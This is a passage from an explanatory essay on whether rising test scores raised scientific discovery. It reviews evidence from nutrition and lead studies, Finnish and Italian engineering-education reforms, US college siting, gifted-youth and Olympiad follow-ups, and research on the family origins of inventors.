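The 46 percent figure is uncertain. Among men who could get one of the drinks in their first two years, those from atole villages earned an average of $1.45 an hour and those from fresco villages $1.27, a difference of 18 cents. Among the other men, the difference was 3 cents. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a simple estimate of 15 cents an hour, or about 10 percent. Hoddinott and colleagues then adjusted for differences between villages, families and local economies, which raised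 the estimate to 67 cents. Some adjustment makes sense, since fathers in the fresco villages had about one more grade of schooling, but the adjustments more than quadrupled the estimate, so it depends heavily on their being right. The adjusted estimate's margin of error runs from 16 cents to $1.17. The analysis also covers only about half of the original boys, and with four villages, anything else that happened in one of them could distort the result.

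The results of a later follow-up were less clear. In *Influence of enhanced nutrition and psychosocial stimulation in early childhood*, Ramírez-Luzuriaga, DiGirolamo and colleagues (2021) tested 1,268 participants aged 40 to 57 on working memory, attention and the ability to switch between tasks. People who could get atole for only part of the period from conception to age two scored better overall than those who couldn't get it at all during that period. But people who could get it for the whole period showed no clear benefit, although they should have benefited most if more of the drink did more good.

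Ramírez-Luzuriaga and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of programmes for children under five. Teaching parents to respond to and play with their children raised development scores by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, while food supplements raised them by less than 0.1. Many children in those trials were probably better fed than the Guatemalan villagers, and so had less to gain from extra food.

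### Taking lead out of petrol

Lead harms the growing brain, and children absorb four to five times as much of it from their surroundings as adults do. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and car exhausts spread it through the air. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, reports that nearly 80 percent of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976–80. American health authorities now recommend action at 3.5 micrograms. The United States phased out leaded petrol for cars between the 1970s and 1996.

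McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of about 824 million IQ points because of lead. The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news site, reports the average loss as 2.6 points per person. The loss was greatest for people born in the mid-to-late 1960s, at about 6 points. McFarland and colleagues estimated each birth cohort's blood lead levels in childhood, then applied the relationship between lead and IQ found in other research. They didn't compare these people's IQ scores with those of an unexposed group.

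Each extra microgram of lead seems to do more harm at low levels than at high ones. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites an estimate that IQ falls by 7.4 points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. If so, a clean-up that cuts a child's level from 30 to 10 prevents just a quarter of the damage, and removing the remaining lead would prevent the rest.

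Lead can't explain the long rise in test scores, because it lowered them for much of the century. American scores kept rising while exposure grew, so other improvements must have outweighed the damage. Removing lead from petrol mostly spared later children the losses that earlier ones had suffered. This may have helped scores from about the 1980s on, but it explains little of the gain between 1909 and 2013.

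### Did better nutrition drive the Flynn effect?

The British psychologist Richard Lynn thought that better nutrition had helped raise intelligence scores. In "The Role of Nutrition in Secular Increases in Intelligence" (1990), he pointed out that height in developed countries had risen by about one standard deviation in fifty years, roughly as much as intelligence scores, and that head size had grown too. Since better food makes children taller, he reasoned, it probably also gives them larger and better-developed brains. Lynn later added that babies and toddlers had been gaining on developmental tests about as fast as older children gained on IQ tests. Schooling can't explain these early gains, because the children hadn't started school.

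Flynn accepted that nutrition mattered in the early twentieth century but doubted that it had raised scores much in rich countries since about 1950. In "Requiem for Nutrition as the Cause of IQ Gains" (2009), he calculated that British schoolchildren had gained about 14 points on Raven's tests since the early 1940s, and argued that trends in height and scores were largely independent. Better food should help poorly fed children most, and so raise low scores more than high ones. The Norwegian gains broadly fit that pattern, but Flynn reported that the Dutch gains were uniform.

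A German blockade caused a famine in the western cities of the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45. Babies whose mothers went hungry late in pregnancy had lower birth weights, but when Zena Stein, Mervyn Susser and colleagues examined the scores of Dutch conscripts in 1972, they found no sign that men who had been in the womb during the famine did worse on Raven's at 19. If a famine did not lower scores, the modest improvements in the Dutch diet after 1950 are unlikely to have added 20 points. However, the famine lasted only about half a year, and most of these mothers had eaten reasonably well before it, so it is much weaker evidence about diets that are poor throughout childhood, like those in the Guatemalan villages.

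Flynn has the better argument for rich countries after 1950. Lynn's explanation remains plausible for earlier decades and for poorer countries, where many children still lacked basic nutrients long after the war. Even in those cases, nutrition would be only part of the explanation, along with better schooling and smaller families, which often came at the same time. The gains among babies are Lynn's strongest evidence, although parents may also have changed how they talked to and played with their children.

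### Why a repair works only once

Iodine also shows why better nutrition could not have kept scores rising for a whole century. In a deficient area, the first half-teaspoon of iodised salt a day may protect a child from losing 15 points. A second half-teaspoon adds nothing because the thyroid already has enough iodine, and far too much can harm it. Children born in the first few years after 1924 benefited most. Later children kept the gain but did not score another 15 points higher than those before them.

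The same is true of the other two cases. Extra protein helps a child who lacks it, and the amount of lead in a child's blood can't fall below zero. Each measure can at most bring a child up to the level of one who never had the problem. To raise scores by 3 points every decade in this way, researchers would have had to find and correct another deficiency as large as America's iodine shortage about every ten years.

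Some of these deficiencies have not been fully corrected. Adhvaryu and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that nearly 2 billion people did not get enough iodine. This helps explain how scores can still rise in poorer countries after levelling off in richer ones.

These cases do show discoveries raising ability, which is the last of the four links in the sceptic's argument. Marine's experiment led to iodised salt within a decade, and the next generation was more able as a result. For the gains to build on each other, that generation would have had to find another improvement of similar size. But every success leaves fewer deficiencies to repair. Once a population has enough iodine and food and little exposure to lead, further gains require something that improves a healthy brain, and none of these measures does that.

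Correcting a girl's poor nutrition may also give her future children a better start. Jere Behrman and colleagues reported in 2009 that women who had received atole as girls had babies about 116 grams heavier than those of women who had received fresco. But this benefit comes from correcting poor nutrition, so a woman who was already well fed as a girl has little of it to pass on.

### The unmeasured effect on discovery

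Nobody appears to have studied whether iodine, lead or early nutrition affected how many people became scientists or obtained patents. The Guatemalan trial is too small to help, because fewer than 3 percent of the adults whom Maluccio and colleagues studied, at most 44 people, had continued beyond secondary school. The nearest evidence comes from Switzerland, which introduced iodised salt in the early 1920s. People born afterwards in iodine-deficient areas were more likely to enter more mentally demanding occupations, but few such occupations involve research.

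The American estimate gives an idea of how large an effect to look for. If iodine deficiency lowered every score in the affected quarter of the population by 15 points, from an average of 100 to 85, only 0.13 percent of that quarter would score above 130, compared with 2.28 percent of everyone else. The national share would be 1.74 percent. Eliminating the deficiency would raise it to 2.28 percent, an increase of about 31 percent. The increase would be smaller if high scorers lost less than 15 points.

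An increase of 31 percent is valuable, but it is far smaller than the elevenfold increase Flynn calculated for the Netherlands. It would also have reached research slowly, because a child born in 1925 didn't turn 40 until 1965. By then the number of American researchers had grown so much that a one-time gain of this size would be hard to see in national patent totals.

Researchers could look for an effect of iodised salt on invention by comparing places. They would need to link patents to inventors' birthplaces and birth years, then check whether people born after 1924 in areas with a lot of goitre began to catch up with other Americans in patenting. A similar test could look for harm from lead, since exposure rose and then fell by different amounts in different places. If lead reduced invention, the loss should be greatest among people who grew up near busy roads in the 1960s and early 1970s.

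## New technical universities and the number of inventors

Economists have tried to measure how university education affected invention, though nobody has measured the effect of iodised salt. They had more reason to expect an effect from university than from compulsory schooling, because inventors tend to be highly educated. A third of the Finnish inventors who patented in the United States between 1988 and 1996 had a university degree in engineering, compared with about 2 percent of other working-age Finns.

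That gap doesn't show that the degree made them inventors, because a teenager who builds radios for fun may go on to study engineering but might have patented something without the degree. As with compulsory schooling, researchers get around this by studying reforms that gave only some people the extra education.

### Three new universities in Finland

In 1950, only two Finnish universities taught engineering, a large one in Helsinki and a small Swedish-speaking one in Turku, both in the south. The University of Oulu, over 600 kilometres north of Helsinki, began teaching it in 1959. Tampere followed in 1965 and Lappeenranta, in the east, in 1969. The number of new engineering students rose from 600 to 1,800 a year in less than two decades.

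Toivanen and Väänänen (2011), in *Education and Invention*, used this expansion to estimate how an engineering degree changes a person's chance of patenting. They linked American patents to Finnish population records for people born between 1932 and 1963. They measured the distance from each person's birthplace to the nearest university that taught engineering when that person turned 18. Someone born in Oulu in 1935 had to move to the far south to study engineering, while someone born there ten years later could stay at home.

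The figures for the region around Oulu show how the method works.

| Share of people born in the region | Turned 18 in 1950–58 | Turned 18 in 1960–68 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became engineers | 0.73% | 2.23% | +1.50 |
| Became inventors | 0.045% | 0.186% | +0.142 |

Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.142 / 1.50 = 0.094, or about 9 more inventors for every 100 more engineers. The same calculation gives about 11 for the Tampere region and 8 for the Lappeenranta region, but only 2 to 4 for the Helsinki region, which had a technical university throughout. The numbers of inventors are small, though. The Oulu region had 10 in the older group and 59 in the younger one, and the Lappeenranta region had 14 and 22.

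The main analysis applies the same reasoning to the whole country. Being born 100 kilometres closer to a technical university raised the chance of getting an engineering degree by about a tenth. The degree raised the chance of obtaining at least one American patent in those nine years by about 11 percentage points, or 15 after Toivanen and Väänänen adjusted for the father's education. With that adjustment, every three additional engineers produced about one additional patent. The margin of error is wide, from almost no patents per additional engineer to about 0.6.

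The estimated effect of an engineering degree is two to three times the raw gap between engineers and other people, which is only 5 percentage points. In Norway, by contrast, the raw difference overstated the effect of schooling on test scores. Toivanen and Väänänen suggest that inventive people are less likely than others to choose a long university course, and that a nearby university attracted some of them. They also accept that the regions around technical universities may have had more of the industries in which people patent. If so, the estimate includes some of the effect of local industry. The universities' opening dates allow comparisons within a region over time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

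To estimate the national effect, Toivanen and Väänänen calculated how many patents Finns would have obtained if everyone's nearest technical university had been the one in Helsinki. The total was 13 to 20 percent lower, depending on the model. *Education and invention* (Toivanen and Väänänen 2016), the journal version, describes the result as a 20 percent increase. This slightly understates the effect, because a total that is 20 percent lower without the new universities is 25 percent higher with them.

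The calculation ignores the possibility that the new engineers would have contributed more to the economy in another occupation, even if they had patented less. Toivanen and Väänänen (2013), in *Does education lead to more innovation?*, also caution that the result may not hold outside postwar Finland. They show a correlation of 0.98 between the number of American patents granted to Finns each year from 1981 to 2007 and the number of new engineering students thirty years earlier. Like Woodley's correlation between innovation and inherited intelligence, this is weak evidence, because both series rose over time.

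In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues applied the distance method to the parents of 1.45 million Finns and found that a parent's master's degree greatly raised the child's chance of becoming an inventor. The method is less convincing here, because parents who grew up near a university may have raised their children near one too. Still, parents' education seems to affect their children's inventiveness as well as their test scores, which matters for any feedback loop between generations.

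### Italian technical students after 1961

Researchers know more about what students in Italy would have done without university. Until 1960, only graduates of academic high schools could study science or engineering at an Italian university. Pupils at industrial high schools learned applied science and then usually went straight to work. Industry wanted more engineers, so a 1961 law opened these university courses to industrial students, with a limit on places until 1965.

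In *Scientific Education and Innovation*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017) used school, employment and patent records to follow 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973. By 2010, 869 of them had patented something. They measured how the share of inventors among industrial students changed after the reform, then subtracted the change among academic students, who had always been able to study science and engineering at university. Among students who finished school from 1965 on, the share of industrial students completing a science or engineering degree rose by about 17 percentage points relative to academic students.

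The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of students who became inventors. Bianchi and Giorcelli grouped students by their marks in the final school exam.

| Industrial students | Finished school 1961–64 | Finished 1965–68 | Finished 1969–73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |
| Other three quarters | −0.1 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| All | 0.0 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Before the reform, 7.4 percent of the top quarter had become inventors, so a fall of 3 to 4 points means that this group produced roughly half as many inventors as expected. The share among the other students rose by 1.2 points in the middle period and showed no clear change in the other periods. Because there were three times as many of these students, their gain roughly offset the loss at the top, and the overall change of +0.4 could easily be due to chance. Many more industrial students went to university,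 but the number of inventors among them did not clearly rise, and in the last group it fell.

The best explanation is that the degree changed which jobs these students took. Before the reform, the most able industrial students often worked for manufacturing firms. Bianchi explains in Kellogg Insight's *STEM Degrees Are Good for Careers* (2017) that they worked close to the machines, and that part of their job was to "make their machines a little better". One patented a way to remove acidic gases from gas mixtures, and another patented a device for testing industrial power screwdrivers.

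A degree let them become self-employed engineers or take public jobs that had been closed to people with only a high school diploma. These were good jobs, but the people in them rarely patented. In the Milan data as a whole, 1.6 percent of private employees had patented something, compared with 0.6 percent of self-employed engineers and none of the central government employees.

Students with lower marks tended to stay in manufacturing or other private firms, where the degree helped them reach management. About 2.1 percent of managers in private firms had patented, compared with 0.1 percent of manual workers. Firms sometimes name managers on patents for work that others did, which may explain some of the gain in patenting among these students.

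University also changed what people invented. Industrial students who had taken a degree patented less in mechanics and industrial processes and more in chemistry, medicine and information technology, the fields where academic students had been more active. Before the reform, about 37 percent of all inventors from industrial schools had a patent in at least one of those three fields. That share rose by 21 to 26 percentage points for those who left school after 1964. Industrial students who didn't take a degree showed no similar move into chemistry and medicine, so a general change in technology probably didn't cause the shift. This is the study's clearest evidence that the teaching itself mattered, and not just the jobs a degree made available.

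The inventions that Italy lost may not have been very valuable. Filing in the United States costs an Italian inventor more than filing at home, so American patents tend to cover better inventions, and 301 of the 869 inventors had at least one. Among students who took a degree, Bianchi and Giorcelli found no significant fall in the top students' chance of obtaining an American patent, and a rise of about 4 to 5 percentage points for the others. Since Toivanen and Väänänen counted only American patents, the Finnish and Italian results are closer than they first appear. But when Bianchi and Giorcelli included industrial students who hadn't taken a degree, American patents also fell more among the top quarter than among the rest.

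The comparison with academic students also has a weakness. Bianchi (2015), in *The General Equilibrium Effects of Educational Expansion*, warns that a reform like this can affect people who would have gone to university anyway, for example by changing the quality of teaching or the value of a degree. Some academic students seem to have avoided science courses once industrial students arrived. However, the share of inventors among the best academic students stayed about the same, so a change in the comparison group probably doesn't explain why that share fell among the best industrial students.

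Bianchi and Giorcelli's results suggest that the effect of a science degree depends partly on whether employers offer graduates work that leads to inventions. Economists have started to examine education and innovation policies together, for example in *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato 2020; published in a journal in 2025).

### Colleges, prisons and patents

A new university also brings people to a town, and some of them would invent things even without studying there. To measure a university's effect on local invention, researchers need to know how many patents the same town would have produced without it. Many studies, including the Finnish one, treat the locations of new universities as if they were random. Andrews argues in *The Role of Universities in Local Invention* (2018) that this greatly overstates the effect, because the places that got universities already differed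 from other places.

*How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?* (Andrews, 2023) compared American counties that got a college with counties that nearly got the same one. Some sites were chosen at random, as when North Dakota drew lots in 1882 to place its two universities. In Georgia, a committee voted 23 times without a majority for either Atlanta or Macon, then chose Atlanta by one vote for the college now known as Georgia Tech. The American Economic Association's *Colleges and local economic growth* (2023) reports that Andrews found 63 runner-up sites where the decision was close enough to random, and used patents from 1836 to 2010.

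Counties that got a college produced 62 percent more patents a year than the runners-up, but their population was also about 65 percent larger. Patents per resident were therefore roughly the same as in the runners-up (1.62 / 1.65 ≈ 0.98).

Some of the runners-up got another state institution as a consolation, such as a prison, an insane asylum or the state capital. Patenting in these counties differed only slightly from patenting in the counties with colleges. A prison doesn't train engineers, but it employs people and helps a town grow. A college's focus on technical subjects also made little difference to patenting.

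Andrews then matched the names on patents to old college yearbooks and found that only 12 percent of the patents in a college's county came from that college's alumni or faculty. If a runner-up county produces 100 patents and a college county 162, the college's alumni and faculty account for about 19 of the 162. Even if none of those 19 would have existed without the college, they make up less than a third of the additional 62.

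The 2018 draft estimated a 40 percent effect on patents. Adjusting for population removed about two thirds of that effect, and the rest could have been due to chance. People who had moved to the county produced almost three quarters of its patents. If they would have invented just as much elsewhere, the college moved invention around the country without adding to it. Andrews (2017), an even earlier draft, also found effects on invention in nearby areas, which suggests that the country gained some patents overall. But it found no evidence that colleges increased invention more than other policies that made towns grow by a similar amount.

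These figures are much better evidence of a college's effect on its county than of how teaching affects its students. Someone who studies at Georgia Tech and then patents a machine in California adds nothing to Atlanta's total. The Finnish and Italian studies are better tests of teaching because they followed individuals and could count their patents wherever in the country they worked.

Comparing counties can also miss the benefits of an invention that spreads. In *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output*, Andrews studied colleges that states founded with grants of federal land, largely to teach farming and engineering. Counties that got a college produced more inventions than the runner-up counties, including agricultural ones, but the estimated gains in crop yields and farm output were small and imprecise. The inventions may have done little for farmers,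 or farmers in the runner-up counties may have used them too, so that both groups improved and the difference between them stayed small.

### Large effects on individuals and flat national growth

Comparisons between people can show that education has a large effect on invention even when a country's number of inventors stays flat. Suppose a degree doubles anyone's chance of becoming an inventor. In the first generation, half of 2,000 people have a degree. If 10 percent of the graduates and 5 percent of the others invent something, there are 100 + 50 = 150 inventors. In the next generation, all 2,000 people have a degree, but the remaining problems are harder and only 7.5 percent invent something, so there are again 150 inventors. Education still doubles the number of inventors, because without degrees there would have been only 75.

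The Finnish and Italian studies can't detect this kind of change because they compare people within a generation, and growing difficulty affects everyone in it. Their results are therefore compatible with a fall in national research productivity, meaning less technological progress per researcher.

Competition between inventors can also make education's effect on individuals larger than its effect on the country. If two engineers are close to the same invention, a better education may help one of them patent it first. That person gains a patent, the other loses one, and the country gets the invention at most slightly sooner. Toivanen and Väänänen's estimate for Finland doesn't account for this.

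Patents also vary enormously in value, but a simple count weights them equally. Toivanen and Väänänen therefore also counted how often later patents cited each invention, a rough sign of its importance. An engineering degree raised this number in their simpler analysis, but once they accounted for the father's education, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence that the new universities led to more patents is therefore stronger than the evidence that they led to more important ones. None of these studies measures unpatented discoveries, such as most results in mathematics and basic physics.

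Even if the Finnish estimate is right, it describes a one-time rise. If the new universities increase patenting by 25 percent over thirty years, they add about 0.75 percentage points a year to its growth while the number of working engineers is rising. Once engineers retire as fast as new ones graduate, patenting stays at the higher level, but the universities no longer add to its growth. To keep adding to growth, Finland would have had to keep increasing the number of engineers it trained, and it would eventually have run out of young people who wanted to be engineers.

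## The most able and their share of discovery

The studies of engineers and patents mostly count minor and great inventors equally. If a few exceptionally able people make most of the important discoveries, their number matters more than the average test score. Flynn relied on this idea when he expected a Dutch renaissance. His expectation makes sense only if very high ability leads to more discovery and rising scores produced more people with that ability.

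### Chollet's claim about high scores

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, questioned the value of very high ability in a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes his argument. Chollet accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed than someone with an IQ of 70, but he sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have an impact than someone with 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet notes that "legions of mediocre scientists" have similar scores. He asks how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with an IQ of 170 or more will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

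These examples can't settle the matter, because far more people score in the 120s than above 150. On a normal curve, 6.8 percent of people score between 120 and 130 and 0.04 percent score above 150, so the first group is about 160 times as large. Even if each person above 150 were 20 times as likely to make a great discovery, the group in the 120s would still include about eight times as many people who made one. To test Chollet's claim, researchers have to start with people whose scores they know and see what share go on to discover something.

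A single score also depends on the test. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected gifted children for a long-term study using the Stanford–Binet, which was highly verbal at the time. He turned away Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) argue in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that a mathematics test would have identified both. This supports Chollet's point that one IQ score can miss a great scientist, but it doesn't show that ability stops mattering above 130, since the test may have measured the wrong ability.

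### Differences within the top 1 percent

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Children who scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at about 12 or 13, four or five years early. Able and exceptionally able children both get nearly everything right on ordinary tests for that age, but their scores spread out on the SAT. A mathematics score of 390 put a child in the top 1 in 100, 500 in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. Children could also qualify with a high verbal score.

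The table shows how many participants had a doctorate, including degrees in law and medicine, by the age of about 33.

| Group | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|
| All Americans | 1% |
| Top 1 in 100 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | just over 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | just over 50% |

Stanley's team recruited the most able group up to ten years after the first, so a general change in education could explain part of the difference. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow avoided this problem in 2005 by comparing participants recruited at the same time. The top quarter of the early groups averaged 620 on the mathematics section at age 12, and the bottom quarter averaged 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more science and mathematics doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter.

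*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports what 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 in ability later achieved. About 15 percent had at least one patent, compared with 1 percent of Americans, and 24 percent had a peer-reviewed publication. In a similar group recruited by Duke University, 9 percent had a patent and 39 percent a publication. The top 1 percent begins at an IQ of about 137, and nearly everyone in these two groups had an estimated IQ of at least 160. So the study compares people at roughly the levels Chollet had in mind and finds no point beyond which more ability stops helping.

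Ability seems to help people do research as well as qualify for it. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 participants from the top 1 percent. They compared people with the same level of highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

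However, the study also gave high scorers the chance to attend summer programmes that taught a year-long school subject in three weeks. Some of their later success may come from these courses, or from the confidence and contacts they gained there.

Career choice also mattered a great deal. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children with people who had been graduate students in leading American science, mathematics and engineering departments in 1992. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 percent of the former graduate students had a patent, compared with 14.5 percent of the high scorers and 19 percent of those who had qualified on mathematics. The graduate students had already chosen fields in which people often patent, while many of the high scorers became doctors, lawyers or executives.

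Chollet is also right that one number leaves a lot out. Among 563 participants who took spatial ability tests as teenagers, mathematics and verbal scores together explained 10.5 percent of the differences in the kind of creative work they had produced by age 48, such as patents or biology papers. Adding the spatial score raised this to 18 percent. Lubinski and Benbow estimate that talent searches miss about half of the top 1 percent in spatial ability because the SAT doesn't measure it.

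### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

One patent or paper is a small achievement compared with Watson's discovery. Mathematics offers better evidence about exceptional achievement. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six school pupils, who try to solve six hard problems for a maximum of 42 points.

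Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Only 22 percent of all contestants got the doctorate, but a contestant who scored ten points more than another was about 10 percentage points more likely to get it. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

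The differences were largest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. The exact ratio is uncertain because only about 0.2 percent of the contestants, or roughly ten people, won a Fields Medal. But a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that differences in ability at the very top matter more for major discoveries than for routine research.

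Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether innate or learned through practice. Olympiad problems resemble mathematical research more than most tests resemble the work of most sciences, so the link between scores and discovery may be weaker in fields such as biology.

The Olympiad also makes it possible to see how people of roughly equal ability fare with different opportunities. The next table compares contestants from poorer countries with those from high-income countries who competed in the same year and got the same score.

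| Country's income | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 percentage points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |
| Lower middle | 10 percentage points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Upper middle | 4 percentage points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |

The percentages for publications and citations are differences in logarithms, which overstate large gaps. In ordinary percentages, the figures for low-income countries are closer to 29% and 43%.

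Contestants from poorer countries may have had worse universities or needed a better-paid job. Or they may have trained harder for the contest, so that the same score reflected less ability, or cared less about mathematics for its own sake. Agarwal and Gaule found no clear sign that medallists from low-income countries who left mathematics had moved to other academic subjects or to visible jobs in industry.

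If all contestants had been as productive as those from rich countries, they would have published about 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations. This loss is fairly small, but it covers only teenagers who had already reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people and supplied 48 percent of the contestants. The limit of six contestants per country explains some of this gap, since China can't send a larger team than Luxembourg. Even so, a gifted child whose school teaches little mathematics is unlikely to reach a national team, and the calculation omits that loss.

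### Inventors' scores and their families

Finnish records link men's scores on an army test to their later patents. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues used these records in *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017) to compare the effects of ability and family background. Their main result, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), is that IQ accounts for 66 percent of the variation their model captures in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16 percent. Parents' education is the largest factor for doctors and lawyers, at 40 and 53 percent respectively.

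The 66 percent is a share of the variation the model explains, which may be only a small part of the variation in who becomes an inventor. IQ could therefore be the best available predictor and still leave most of the outcome unexplained. If the model explained 5 percent of all the variation, for example, IQ would account for 3.3 percent. Agarwal and Gaule accordingly describe the same study as finding a "relatively weak" correlation between test scores and invention.

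To separate ability from family background, Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age, whose parents, family income and neighbourhood were much the same. The effect of IQ remained. But a high score raised a man's chance of inventing by more if his father had a high income, which suggests that Finland was losing potential inventors among the able sons of poorer fathers. In their later paper on parents' education, Aghion and colleagues found that the link between parents' income and invention shrank greatly once they accounted for that education. Knowledge of what scientists and engineers do may therefore have mattered more than money.

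The gap between families is much wider in the United States. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

Early test scores explain less than a third of the gap in how often children from high- and low-income families become inventors, according to *Nature Versus Nurture*, NBER's summary of the study. Opportunity Insights, the research group behind the study, reports that low-income children who scored in the top 5 percent on third-grade mathematics tests, at about age eight, were no more likely to become inventors than children from affluent families who scored below average.

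By eighth grade, at about 13, differences in test scores explain half of the gap, because poorer children fall further behind at school. A score at 13 already reflects some of the opportunities a child has had. The study of precocious youth selected its participants at that age, so its results show the value of ability at 13, however the children acquired it. Bell and colleagues work back from the trend in scores to estimate that ability at birth explains only 5.7 percent of the gap. This figure is much less secure than those for schoolchildren because there are no mathematics scores at birth.

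Bell and colleagues emphasize exposure to invention, because children who grow up in areas with many inventors are more likely to become inventors themselves. They also find that students from rich and poor families patent at similar rates once they reach universities such as MIT, which suggests that a lack of money isn't the main obstacle in adulthood. This is weaker evidence about childhood, because the poorer students who get into MIT are the ones a lack of money didn't stop.

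### Whether very high scorers became more common

The rise in scores during the twentieth century could have increased the number of very able people only if it reached the top of the distribution. In *Continuing Secular Increases in Intelligence and a Stable Prevalence of High Intelligence Levels*, Teasdale and Owen (1989) found that low scores became rarer among Danish conscripts, but very high scores did not become more common. In *The Generational Intelligence Gains Are Caused by Decreasing Variance in the Lower Half of the Distribution*, Colom, Lluis-Font and Andrés-Pueyo (2005) found a similar pattern in two samples of Spanish children tested about thirty years apart. The average rose by 9.7 points, nearly all of it from gains in the lower half.

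Better nutrition, health care and basic schooling would produce this pattern by helping deprived children most, as they probably did in Norway. A test with too few hard questions would also produce it. If the most able conscripts of one generation answer 58 of 60 questions correctly, the next generation's best can improve by only two, however much more able they are, while scores near 30 can rise much further. Stanley gave 12-year-olds the SAT to avoid this problem.

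*The Flynn Effect Puzzle* (Wai and Putallaz, 2011) used the same solution with a much larger sample. It covered about 1.7 million scores from American children in the top 5 percent who took college entrance exams early, mostly at about 12 or 13, between 1981 and 2010. Their scores rose about as fast as those of the general population, mainly in mathematics, which supports the view that the whole distribution moved upwards.

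Earlier teaching of algebra may account for part of that gain. Lubinski and Benbow argue that the SAT measures reasoning in young children because few of them have studied algebra, so they have to work out methods for themselves. Many American schools began teaching algebra earlier over those decades, so more 12-year-olds may have known the methods already and scored higher without reasoning any better. Flynn's explanation of why younger American pupils made gains at 9 and 13 that were gone by the end of high school would then apply to the most able pupils too.

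The other evidence is also divided. Flynn reported similar gains across the Dutch score distribution, but Platt and colleagues found that the most able American adolescents gained while the least able lost ground. The pattern probably differed between countries. None of this research provides much evidence about the top 1 in 10,000, the level at which the Olympiad results suggest ability matters most. The top 5 percent includes 500 times as many children, so its average could rise without any change among the top 1 in 10,000.

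### What a larger top group would add

The results for precocious youth allow a rough estimate of how much difference more high scorers would make. Of the 563 participants who took the spatial tests, 65, or about 11.5 percent, had a patent by the age of 48. A million adults include 10,000 people in the top 1 percent, and if that rate applied to all of them, about 1,150 would have patents. Since about 10,000 adults in a million have patents, nearly nine in ten patent holders would come from outside the top 1 percent.

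If the average rises by 4 points and the spread stays the same, about 2 percent of people score above the old threshold, so the top group doubles and produces about 2,300 patent holders. If everyone else patents at the old rate, the total then rises from 10,000 to about 11,060, an increase of only 11 percent.

The number of major discoveries could rise by more. If the top 1 percent made half of them, doubling that group would raise the total by almost 50 percent. Nobody knows the true share, and the Olympiad results suggest only that it is larger than that group's share of patents.

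The sceptic's argument therefore depends heavily on whose scores rose. If the gains were mainly in the lower half, the number of potential Fields medallists per million people may have stayed the same while the average rose by 30 points. There would then be little reason to expect a surge in discovery, even if discovery depends strongly on ability. The rise in the average properly tests the sceptic's claim only in countries where scores at the top rose too, and even there the studies can't establish by how much.

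A sceptic can answer that education should have increased discovery anyway, by giving more of the people who were already able a chance to do research. The Finnish and American evidence supports this, since many able children never became inventors for reasons unrelated to their ability. Lubinski and colleagues list the share of people with doctorates in three American studies of the most able 1 percent, and these figures show how far opportunities changed for women.

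| Study and start date | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Terman's study, 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| Precocious youth, 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The share of very able women with doctorates rose sixfold, while men's hardly changed. Few reforms could have expanded the supply of trained talent as much as this. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the share of very able people with doctorates would have risen by about two thirds, from 15.5 to 26 percent, without anyone becoming more intelligent.

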